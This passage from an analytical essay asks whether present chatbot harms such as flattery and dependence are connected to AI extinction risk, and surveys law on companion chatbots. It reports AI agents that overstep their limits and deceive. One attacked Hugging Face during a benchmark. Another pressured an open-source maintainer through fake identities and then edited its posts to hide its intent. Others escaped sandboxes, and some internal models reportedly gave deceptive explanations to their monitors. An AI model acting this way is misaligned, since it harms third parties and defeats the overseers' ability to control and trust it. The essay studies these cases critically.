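The case for talking less about extinction would be stronger if experts agreed that it was a minor concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe.

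| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These percentages are estimates of catastrophic harm, not extinction. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people worldwide. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold as high as 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

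Even so, the ranking is not evidence that experts see the larger dangers as a distraction. It also does not clearly divide present problems from future ones. False information, which chatbots already spread, scores only 0.05 points lower for severity than dangerous capabilities.

The risk closest to the harms of companion chatbots is "overreliance and unsafe use". It ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The rankings differ partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but all could vote on their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may also have missed something the experts cared about. Loneliness or a damaged friendship is unlikely to rank very high on a scale where the top score means a million deaths or a comparable disaster.

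### The reverse charge

People who fear extinction sometimes make the opposite complaint, that present harms distract from a danger that could not be undone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, has complained that smaller modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Swoboda and colleagues explain that the order of priorities could matter because people would probably have only one chance to respond correctly if a superintelligent system threatened humanity. By contrast, a legislature can amend a weak chatbot law the following year.

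The complaint is also that progress on present harms might falsely reassure the public that a company had made AI safe. The company could stop its chatbot from flattering users, pass every test of bias and still be unable to control a much more capable system. Newsom's decisions in California are at least consistent with this worry, since he signed the bills about deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophe. But he gave other reasons for the veto, including the burden on the state's AI companies and the risk that smaller models would escape scrutiny.

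There is even less evidence that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction than there is for the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only the effect of talk of extinction on concern about present harms, so it does not follow that headlines about bias leave concern about extinction unchanged. Concern about extinction surged in the autumn of 2026 despite years of debate about present harms, but it might have surged sooner without that debate.

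Both charges assume that the total amount of attention is more or less fixed, and both lose force when it grows. They differ in what they assume about the probability and scale of extinction, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *N* be the number of people alive, about 8 billion, and *p* the probability that AI kills them all within ten years. Let *r* be the fraction of that risk that some additional effort would remove. The expected number of lives saved is then:

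*N* × *p* × *r*

For comparison, suppose that ChatGPT raises its users' risk of suicide by 1%, which would mean about 8,000 additional deaths in ten years. If the same effort prevented half of them, it would save 4,000 lives. If it instead removed a thousandth of the risk of extinction, it would save more lives than that as long as *p* was above one in 2,000. Hubinger's estimate is more than 200 times that threshold. But if the effort removed only a millionth of the risk, *p* would have to be above 50%. The comparison therefore depends as much on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk of extinction as on how large that risk is.

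This calculation counts only people alive today. Many philosophers who worry about extinction also count future generations, which makes the numbers so large that almost any probability of extinction outweighs every present harm. Loi and colleagues object that this lets one concern override all others by design, and they argue that larger benefits elsewhere cannot cancel out violations of people's rights and dignity. They also think such calculations undervalue the ways present harms can lead to catastrophe through longer chains of events, such as the erosion of democracy leaving societies unable to deal with later threats.

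Like Kasirzadeh, they distrust estimates of *p*. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, considers such estimates prophecies rather than forecasts because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The estimates vary widely. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, while Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a slowdown.

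A probability is not necessarily close to zero just because nobody can measure it, and the 1% figure for suicides in the comparison is also a guess. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that they could not rule out extinction, although they considered it very hard to bring about. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and someone who thinks no estimate can be justified would still disagree about how much attention extinction deserves, even with a complete record of every article, hearing and grant since 2023.

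## Are the two problems separate, or does one lead to the other?

People who weigh lives lost to chatbots against a chance of extinction usually assume that the two problems are separate. If they are connected, work on one may also reduce the other. Suppose that making ChatGPT safer for suicidal users saves 4,000 lives over ten years and also removes a hundred-thousandth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, the reduction would save another 8,000 lives on average. So even a weak connection could matter more than the work's original purpose.

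Some people think the two problems differ in kind, and others trace both to the same fault in how developers train AI. Present harms could also build up into a catastrophe, or skill with people could help an AI system take power. Someone can accept several of these views at once.

### A difference in kind

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak openly about existential risk. In a CNN interview that year, cited by Kasirzadeh, he said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias and other social harms of AI. He said hers were not "existentially serious".

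Hinton is right about the outcomes, since people can recover from many of the harms that chatbots do but not from extinction. For some harms, he is also right about the causes. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A company can correct much of that by training on more varied photographs, but doing so won't help it control a system more capable than its engineers.

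But different outcomes can have the same cause. A virus can give one person a cough and kill another, and one vaccine may protect them both.

Kasirzadeh suggests that the separation is partly an accident of history. Researchers who worried about extinction mostly thought about agents that learn to pursue a goal through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for success. Researchers who studied social harms looked at many other kinds of software. Several prominent writers on extinction also held philosophical views, such as longtermism, which people working on present harms often rejected or found irrelevant. This may explain why the two groups rarely worked together, but it is no reason to think their subjects are unconnected. The technical divide has also narrowed, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train the models behind chatbots and AI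 agents.

### A common cause in training

Jeremy Kahn, a journalist who covers AI, made an early case for a connection in a 2023 Fortune column about Sydney. On this view, a chatbot that harasses its user and a superintelligence that destroys humanity would have the same basic fault: each learned something other than what its developers wanted.

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer. Developers therefore train models to score well on a measurable stand-in, such as users' ratings or the number of tests a piece of code passes, and hope that a high score reflects good work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research says that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviors as they would in ordinary software, and that the process is more like growing something.

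A model can raise its score through flattery when the score comes from people's approval, and by cheating when it comes from completing a task. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents a coding benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The agents instead attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which described the attack as outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

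This account also explains why a fault that is tolerable in a weak system could become dangerous in a strong one. Suppose that a scoring method works well except that it gives full marks for one form of cheating, and that each attempt at the task has a probability *c* of stumbling on it. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts does so is:

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

If *c* is one in 1,000, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of finding the cheat, and 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. Training then reinforces whatever earned the full marks. A system that searches more widely is therefore more likely to find the weak point in the same scoring method.

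Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in a reward model that its developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. In tests with artificial prompts, the model sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also groups together deception, unauthorized access and reward hacking (earning a high reward without achieving the intended result) as forms of misaligned behavior that become more dangerous as models become more capable. The company's remedies include better reward models and training models to be honest about what they have done. Both could plausibly reduce flattery as well.

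Sydney is a weak example of the common cause, because nobody established why it behaved as it did. Flattery is a better example, because researchers can show that reward models often give flattering answers higher scores.

The two problems may also need different solutions even if they share a cause. Huang and Zhang found that models which gave in easily to one kind of objection were no more likely to give in to another. If two forms of sycophancy are that loosely related, training a model not to flatter people may do little to stop it from breaking into a computer. Some social harm can also occur without any fault in training. For example, software that attends meetings in people's place could put an end to those meetings while working as its developers intended.

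Getting from cheating to catastrophe also requires more assumptions than getting from flattery to cheating. A model can learn to exploit a particular test without acquiring a goal it pursues everywhere. The standard doomsday scenario requires a lasting goal and enough power to achieve it, but a badly chosen score explains at most how the goal could go wrong.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive hypothesis" for the standard scenario, in which existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent system. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does little damage but the total may do a great deal.

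The process begins with local disruptions from many AI systems. These disruptions spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more damage than it would have before. Eventually even a modest shock can set off a series of failures that nobody can stop.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalized propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI assistants that also serve as companions can adjust their manipulation to each person's responses. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash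 and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

No single system in this story has the goal of destroying humanity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a 2025 study by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, similarly considers harms that arise when several AI agents interact and that may be impossible to predict from any one agent. It covers sudden failures, such as a blackout in an electricity grid that AI agents control, and slow ones, such as growing political polarization. The study explores scenarios and does not estimate how likely they are.

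For the accumulative hypothesis to come true, every link in the chain has to hold. The table shows what each one requires.

| Link | What must be true | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local disruptions | AI does harm in many different places | Well documented |
| Spread | Harm in one part of society damages others | Good for power grids and financial markets, weak for chatbots |
| Lost resilience | Damage builds up faster than people repair it | No agreed way to measure it |
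| Trigger | A serious shock comes while society is weak | Shocks are common, but nobody can predict their timing |
| Permanent collapse | Survivors never manage to rebuild | No case on a global scale |

Local disruptions are already happening, so four links in the chain remain. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance. At 90% each, it would have about a 66% chance. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the four links, so the calculation only shows how much the result depends on those figures.

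The link about lost resilience carries most of the argument, because harm does not necessarily accumulate just because it continues. Let *h* be the new damage that AI does to public trust each year, and let *k* be the fraction of existing damage that people repair each year. Then:

damage next year = (1 − *k*) × damage this year + *h*

If *h* and *k* stay the same, the total levels off at *h*/*k*. With 2 units of new damage a year and a repair rate of 10%, that limit is 20, so a society that becomes dangerously fragile at 30 units would never reach that point. If the yearly damage doubled to 4 units, the total would rise toward 40 and pass 30 in the 14th year.

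Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, damage also reduces the ability to repair. Distrust, for example, makes it harder for officials to correct false rumors, including those about themselves. If the repair rate fell from 10% to 5%, the total would approach 40 even though AI was doing only 2 units of new damage a year.

Whether a catastrophe follows therefore depends on where the threshold lies, and Kasirzadeh does not specify one. She suggests that researchers could set it using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves this to later work. Until someone does it, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. If a critic pointed to a society that had survived ten years of AI-generated propaganda, a defender could answer that the society had not yet reached the threshold. Climate scientists are in a better position because they can measure greenhouse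 gases and have physical theories about what the gases do.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but it is also evidence of resilience, since supply chains and economies largely recovered.

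Another objection is that the process is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage because it matches how society works, and wants researchers to test the hypothesis with computer simulations. A realistic description of a possible process is a reason to investigate it, but does not show that it is under way.

Kasirzadeh also accepts that many social risks do not lead toward extinction. The death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot is a grave harm, but it does not make a power grid easier to attack. The link is clearer for false political claims, which could hinder a government's response to an emergency.

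Kasirzadeh and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, disagree less than it first appears. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as defining a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which seems to rule out accumulation, where a series of events does great damage only when added together. But Ord's definition concerns the moment at which humanity loses its future, and the causes of that moment could have built up over decades. He also describes climate change as the combined result of small choices by everyone in the world. Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a decisive moment, when the grids fail. Ord's definition is harder to reconcile with a decline that has no such moment.

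### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues described a decline of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, AI systems will outcompete people in one role after another, including paid work and making culture. As the economy and culture come to depend less on people, people will be less able to keep them in line with human values. For instance, a government that relies on workers' taxes has a strong reason to keep workers satisfied. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, the government would have less reason to do so, even if elections continued.

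In this scenario, people would hand over each role because AI did the job better or more cheaply. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, it does not require anything to break down. Factories, markets and ministries could all run more efficiently than before, and no system would have to rebel or deceive anyone.

Sharma and colleagues connect this to ordinary conversations. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. For example, such a team might produce a television series faster than writers working without AI, while the team's own writers keep accepting the assistant's moral judgments instead of making their own. If the team wins the contract because it is faster, the series will express values that its writers do not really hold. If this happens across many companies, much of a country's culture could change without anyone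 wanting it to.

The effect could also compound within one person's life. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice, against their own values, makes their next decision with one fewer friend. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the way people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

Researchers found conversations in which people already relied heavily on AI. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and received complete scripts, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. There are also signs of reliance in public institutions, since some members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches.

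Still, these conversations are far from a loss of human control. Severe cases were rare, and even milder ones were uncommon in software development, which is closer to the work in which teams compete. To change a whole culture, the distortions would also have to push people in similar directions, because unrelated errors would partly cancel out. And people can give up a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not thereby lost power over their life.

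Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, so the study of conversations does not independently confirm the theory. It does offer a possible mechanism for the early stages the theory describes. Sharma and colleagues describe the later stages as more permanent and more deeply built into society than anything they measured.

### Persuasion as a means of taking power

An AI system needs machines or people to act in the physical world. People have keys, passwords and bank accounts, and a system that could win their trust would need fewer other abilities. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence with only a text interface might talk its keepers into releasing it. On this view, the skills that make a companion chatbot appealing would also be useful in a takeover.

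The trials of political persuasion are weak evidence on this question. They measured small average changes in opinion, and agreeing slightly more with a candidate is very different from giving away a password. The average may also be the wrong measure, because a system would need only a few helpers in the right places. If 999 employees refused a request and one agreed, the average effect would be close to zero, but that one employee might be enough. However, any of the other 999 could report the attempt.

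The July security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides more direct evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to solve a difficult hacking exercise by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project. The project required a human maintainer to approve the code, so the agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

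The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI also reported that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It apparently did so because a person was keeping it from finishing its task, the situation Bostrom imagined. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had also met a volunteer who would not accept its code, and neither agent succeeded.

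The test has important limits as evidence of a takeover. The agent was trying to pass an exercise, and the report gives no sign that it wanted lasting power. AISI had removed the usual safeguards. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI does not know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or whether it partly believed they belonged to the exercise.

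Evidence that people grow attached to chatbots is less relevant to the question. Kirk and colleagues showed that people can miss a chatbot after a month of conversations, but nobody asked the participants to do anything for it. In a delusional spiral, the person and the chatbot influence each other, which is different from a chatbot leading someone toward an aim of its own.

Some users offer obedience without being persuaded. Sharma and colleagues describe people who called Claude "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. A system that wanted followers could probably find some. But they might not have access to anything important, and without it even a large number of them might be less useful to the system than one careless engineer who has that access.

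### What the incidents of 2026 change

In the second half of 2026, several developers reported that their own models had got past the limits placed on them. Before then, critics could fairly describe doomsday scenarios as speculation and chatbot harms as fact, but these reports weakened that contrast.

In July, OpenAI stopped using one of its experimental models internally. The model could work alone for long periods, and it repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and reported back when restrictions blocked them. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, it posted on a public website although OpenAI had told it to communicate only through the company's messaging service. OpenAI later fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use.

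The attack on Hugging Face came the same month. Anthropic then disclosed that two of its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. These two cases may be due more to badly arranged tests than to any tendency of the models to escape. Meta has also reported that a model got out of its test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

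In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. In a more serious incident in September, a system in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The usual excuse for such incidents, that the system was in a hacking test with the safeguards removed, does not apply here.

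OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It then had other agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every remaining connection. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that two outside groups found several more vulnerabilities.

OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any such training run before continuing it. Both positions treat training itself as dangerous, even before the public uses the model.

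Fear of losing control therefore no longer rests only on thought experiments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it absurd to race forward "at all costs" given the stakes. Pachocki and Jacob Coxon were both writing about systems their own companies were building.

The incidents support some parts of the doomsday argument much better than others. They show that capable models sometimes break rules to complete a task and that the barriers around them can fail. They also partly support Omohundro's claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, because models with various tasks sought access they did not have. Gallow's milk-delivering machine had no reason to acquire resources, but its task was easy. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, which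 suggests a task's difficulty matters as much as the goal.

None of the published incidents shows a model trying to prevent people from switching it off, or one that could have defeated a determined effort to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm, although by then the agents had been acting on real people and organizations for up to three days. OpenAI was able to halt its training and start again. These cases also cannot be used to calculate a probability of extinction, because AISI cannot say how often the models it tested would behave this way in other conditions.

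These incidents share features with both sides of Hinton's contrast. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the loss of control has already affected outsiders. Like many social harms, the harm was local and mostly repairable, but its cause was a capable system that exceeded its limits, which people who fear extinction have long warned about. A lonely person's dependence on a companion chatbot does not have that cause, and what happened at Hugging Face did not change how dangerous such dependence is to humanity.

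On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had found no reliable way to control these models in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

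Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays the same report's claim that the most advanced internal models gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. The claim comes from unnamed insiders, and a model could learn to do this without any plan to escape. But if it is true, these models tell their overseers what they want to hear, much as a sycophantic chatbot does with its users, and the overseers may not notice when a model needs to be stopped.

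## Which rules and design changes address social harm, and do they help against larger dangers?

If flattery and loss of control partly share a cause, some remedies could work against both. Most chatbot rules that governments have passed aim more narrowly to protect users, especially children, from harm caused by the conversation itself.

### What the law requires of chatbots

California's companion chatbot law has been in force since 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, ChatGPT probably qualifies even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

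A company must tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

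On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. By default, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The defaults also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these defaults. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks. Fines run up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

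The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties don't start until 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law deletes the earlier duties toward minors on 1 January, so for six months companies will apparently have no duty under either law to give children the three-hour reminders. The suicide procedure stays in force throughout.

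Lawmakers also changed how the law treats sycophancy. The earlier draft analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) targeted replies that validate a user's wishes mainly to prolong use. The final law targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which is easier to enforce because nobody has to show the purpose of the validation. But the new wording may miss the most dangerous kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot calmly agrees with a delusion without praising the user. Unlike the final law, the draft would also have given researchers access to anonymized audit data.

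Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Article 50 of the AI Act imposes this duty, except where the fact is obvious. The EU postponed several other parts of the act, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that most of Article 50 now applies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

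Since February 2025, Article 5 of the act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, but only if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving is manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to show significant harm from one more minute of conversation, because the harm might come only from hundreds of such conversations.

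China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government departments, including the internet regulator, issued them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Providers must give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. They must also promptly identify and respond to risks to users. Companies must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In California, by contrast, a company keeps its risk assessment and publishes only a general description of its safety policy.

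### What families have to prove in court

Families who sue over a death rely mostly on older, general rules about dangerous products and careless conduct.

In a defective design claim, the family argues that the chatbot is a product and was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The family does not have to prove carelessness, but it must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. But in the case Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI, a federal judge refused in 2025 to dismiss the design claim on that ground, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

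In a failure-to-warn claim, plaintiffs argue that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company owed users reasonable care, did not take it and so caused the harm. In the coordinated San Francisco cases, families object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and allege that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its effects on people, according to National Law Review. All three theories require proof that the chatbot contributed to the harm. As of early 2026, the court in the Raine case had not ruled on this or on whether ChatGPT was defective, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

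A verdict about social media has improved the families' prospects. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their platforms compulsively since she was a small child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Newsday reports that the jury found the companies negligent in designing or running the platforms, and concluded that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm and that the companies had not adequately warned of dangers they knew about.

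A "substantial factor" need not be the only cause, so a company cannot defeat a family's claim just by pointing out that the child was already unwell.

The companies had also invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the law does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury had been told repeatedly to ignore content (CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Lawyers in the chatbot cases can likewise argue that they are suing over design.

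That argument is harder to make about a chatbot. A jury can assess a feature like autoplay without watching any videos, but to assess flattery it has to read what the chatbot wrote, and the company can then argue that the case is about speech. On the other hand, Section 230 covers content from other people, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. The verdict does not bind other courts, and 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing.

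### Changes to the chatbots themselves

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, welcomed the decision as right but late. The ban can protect only minors whom the company correctly identifies and who do not move to another app. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to follow teenagers who lost access, including those who grieved for a chatbot companion.

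Developers can also train models against flattery, for example by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for flattering answers. In the earlier business plan example, training with β at 0.1 and without a penalty produced a model that flattered 98% of the time. A penalty of 0.405 cancels the raters' preference for flattery, so the model flatters 50% of the time, as it did before training. With a penalty of 0.625, it flatters about 10% of the time.

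The hard part is telling flattery from deserved praise. If the program that applies the penalty also penalizes deserved praise, the model will learn to discourage people with good plans as well. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 may be an example, since its replies are slightly more discouraging.

GPT-5.4 supported delusions far less often than GPT-4o in Moore and colleagues' test, which is some evidence that developers can make progress. But OpenAI changed much else between the two models, and nobody has yet shown that such improvements lead to fewer breakdowns or deaths.

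Tests also need to be long enough, because many of the failures in Tang and colleagues' experiment came only after the fifth turn. Adam's Law requires companies to describe how they test for harm to children, but it sets no minimum length for the test conversations. A company could comply even if its tests ended too early to catch such failures.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two are directly relevant to companion chatbots, since a model that cares about a user's agency should not make their decisions for them or try to keep them talking. The values can conflict, for example when a lonely user asks for a devoted partner who never disagrees. OpenAI treats instructions as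 usually the clearest sign of what people value, but lets the model use judgment. Using judgment may produce better answers in unusual cases, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model shows care than whether it follows a specific rule. The document states OpenAI's aims and is not evidence that the models meet them.

### A named person behind each agent

Scott Shambaugh never chose to talk to the agent that attacked him, so better conversation would not have helped him. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposes "authorized agency" as a way to let agents act without treating them as legal persons. He fears that personhood would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set in motion.

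The proposal has four parts. An *authority envelope* defines what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. Permission to "use email" is too broad, so the envelope should specify which messages the agent may send to which people. A *human-of-record* is a publicly named person who approved the envelope and answers for the agent, even if it exceeds its limits. That person has *interrupt authority*, the right to switch the agent off without penalty. An *answerability chain* lets others trace each action back to the person who authorized it.

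MJ Rathbun's envelope might have let it submit code and answer reviewers, but not publish anything about a named person. Shambaugh would also have known whom to contact. Agents sometimes ignore written instructions, so the owner would have had to enforce the limit by withholding the blog password or approving each post.

The proposal's main weakness is enforcement, because the people most likely to misuse an agent have the least reason to come forward. Websites could require agents to identify themselves, but some companies may resist. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that Amazon has sued Perplexity for allegedly using agents disguised as human users to enter its store. A store that can recognize agents can also shut out its competitors' agents. A public register would expose people who have good reasons for anonymity. A register that only courts could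 open would protect them and still let a victim find the agent's owner.

California has already removed part of the excuse that Schiavi describes, though victims still have to find out whom to sue. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that developers and users of AI cannot defend themselves in the state's courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

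### Which measures help with both problems

The table sorts the main measures by the harm they could prevent.

| Measure | Use against social harm | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that no single family can see | Reveals early failures of containment |
| Outside testing | Finds flattery and support for delusions | Finds deception and attempts to evade limits |
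| Power to stop a system | Takes a harmful chatbot out of use | Halts agents before they do more damage |
| Traceable agents | Lets a victim find the owner | Shows whose agents to switch off |
| Age limits | Keep children away from risky products | Almost none |
| Reminders that the chatbot is a machine | Prevent users from mistaking it for a person | Almost none |
| Training without internet access | Almost none | Keeps an unfinished model away from outside systems |

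Reminders also have limited value against social harm. They could help someone who believes a chatbot is a real woman with an address in New York. But many attached users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and warning labels did not reduce the influence of a flattering chatbot.

Whether a shared measure helps with both problems depends on how a government writes it. Adam's Law requires companies to accept reports about risks to children, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into a company's computers. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but because it concerns catastrophic risk, it would not cover most delusional spirals. The state could combine the two reporting channels, which would help investigators notice when a model that deceives its users also deceives its developers.

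Outside testing comes closer to addressing both social harm and larger dangers. The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed two laws on independent oversight, both of which Anthropic had supported. One requires the state to write rules for organizations that evaluate the safety risks of AI models, and the other creates a register of auditors who must be financially independent of the companies they audit (Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026)). The same testers could check a model for sycophancy and for hacking. In Europe, powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Massa, Grech and Scicluna). These rules require developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents.

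The power to stop an AI system may be uncommon. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. The paper also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume.

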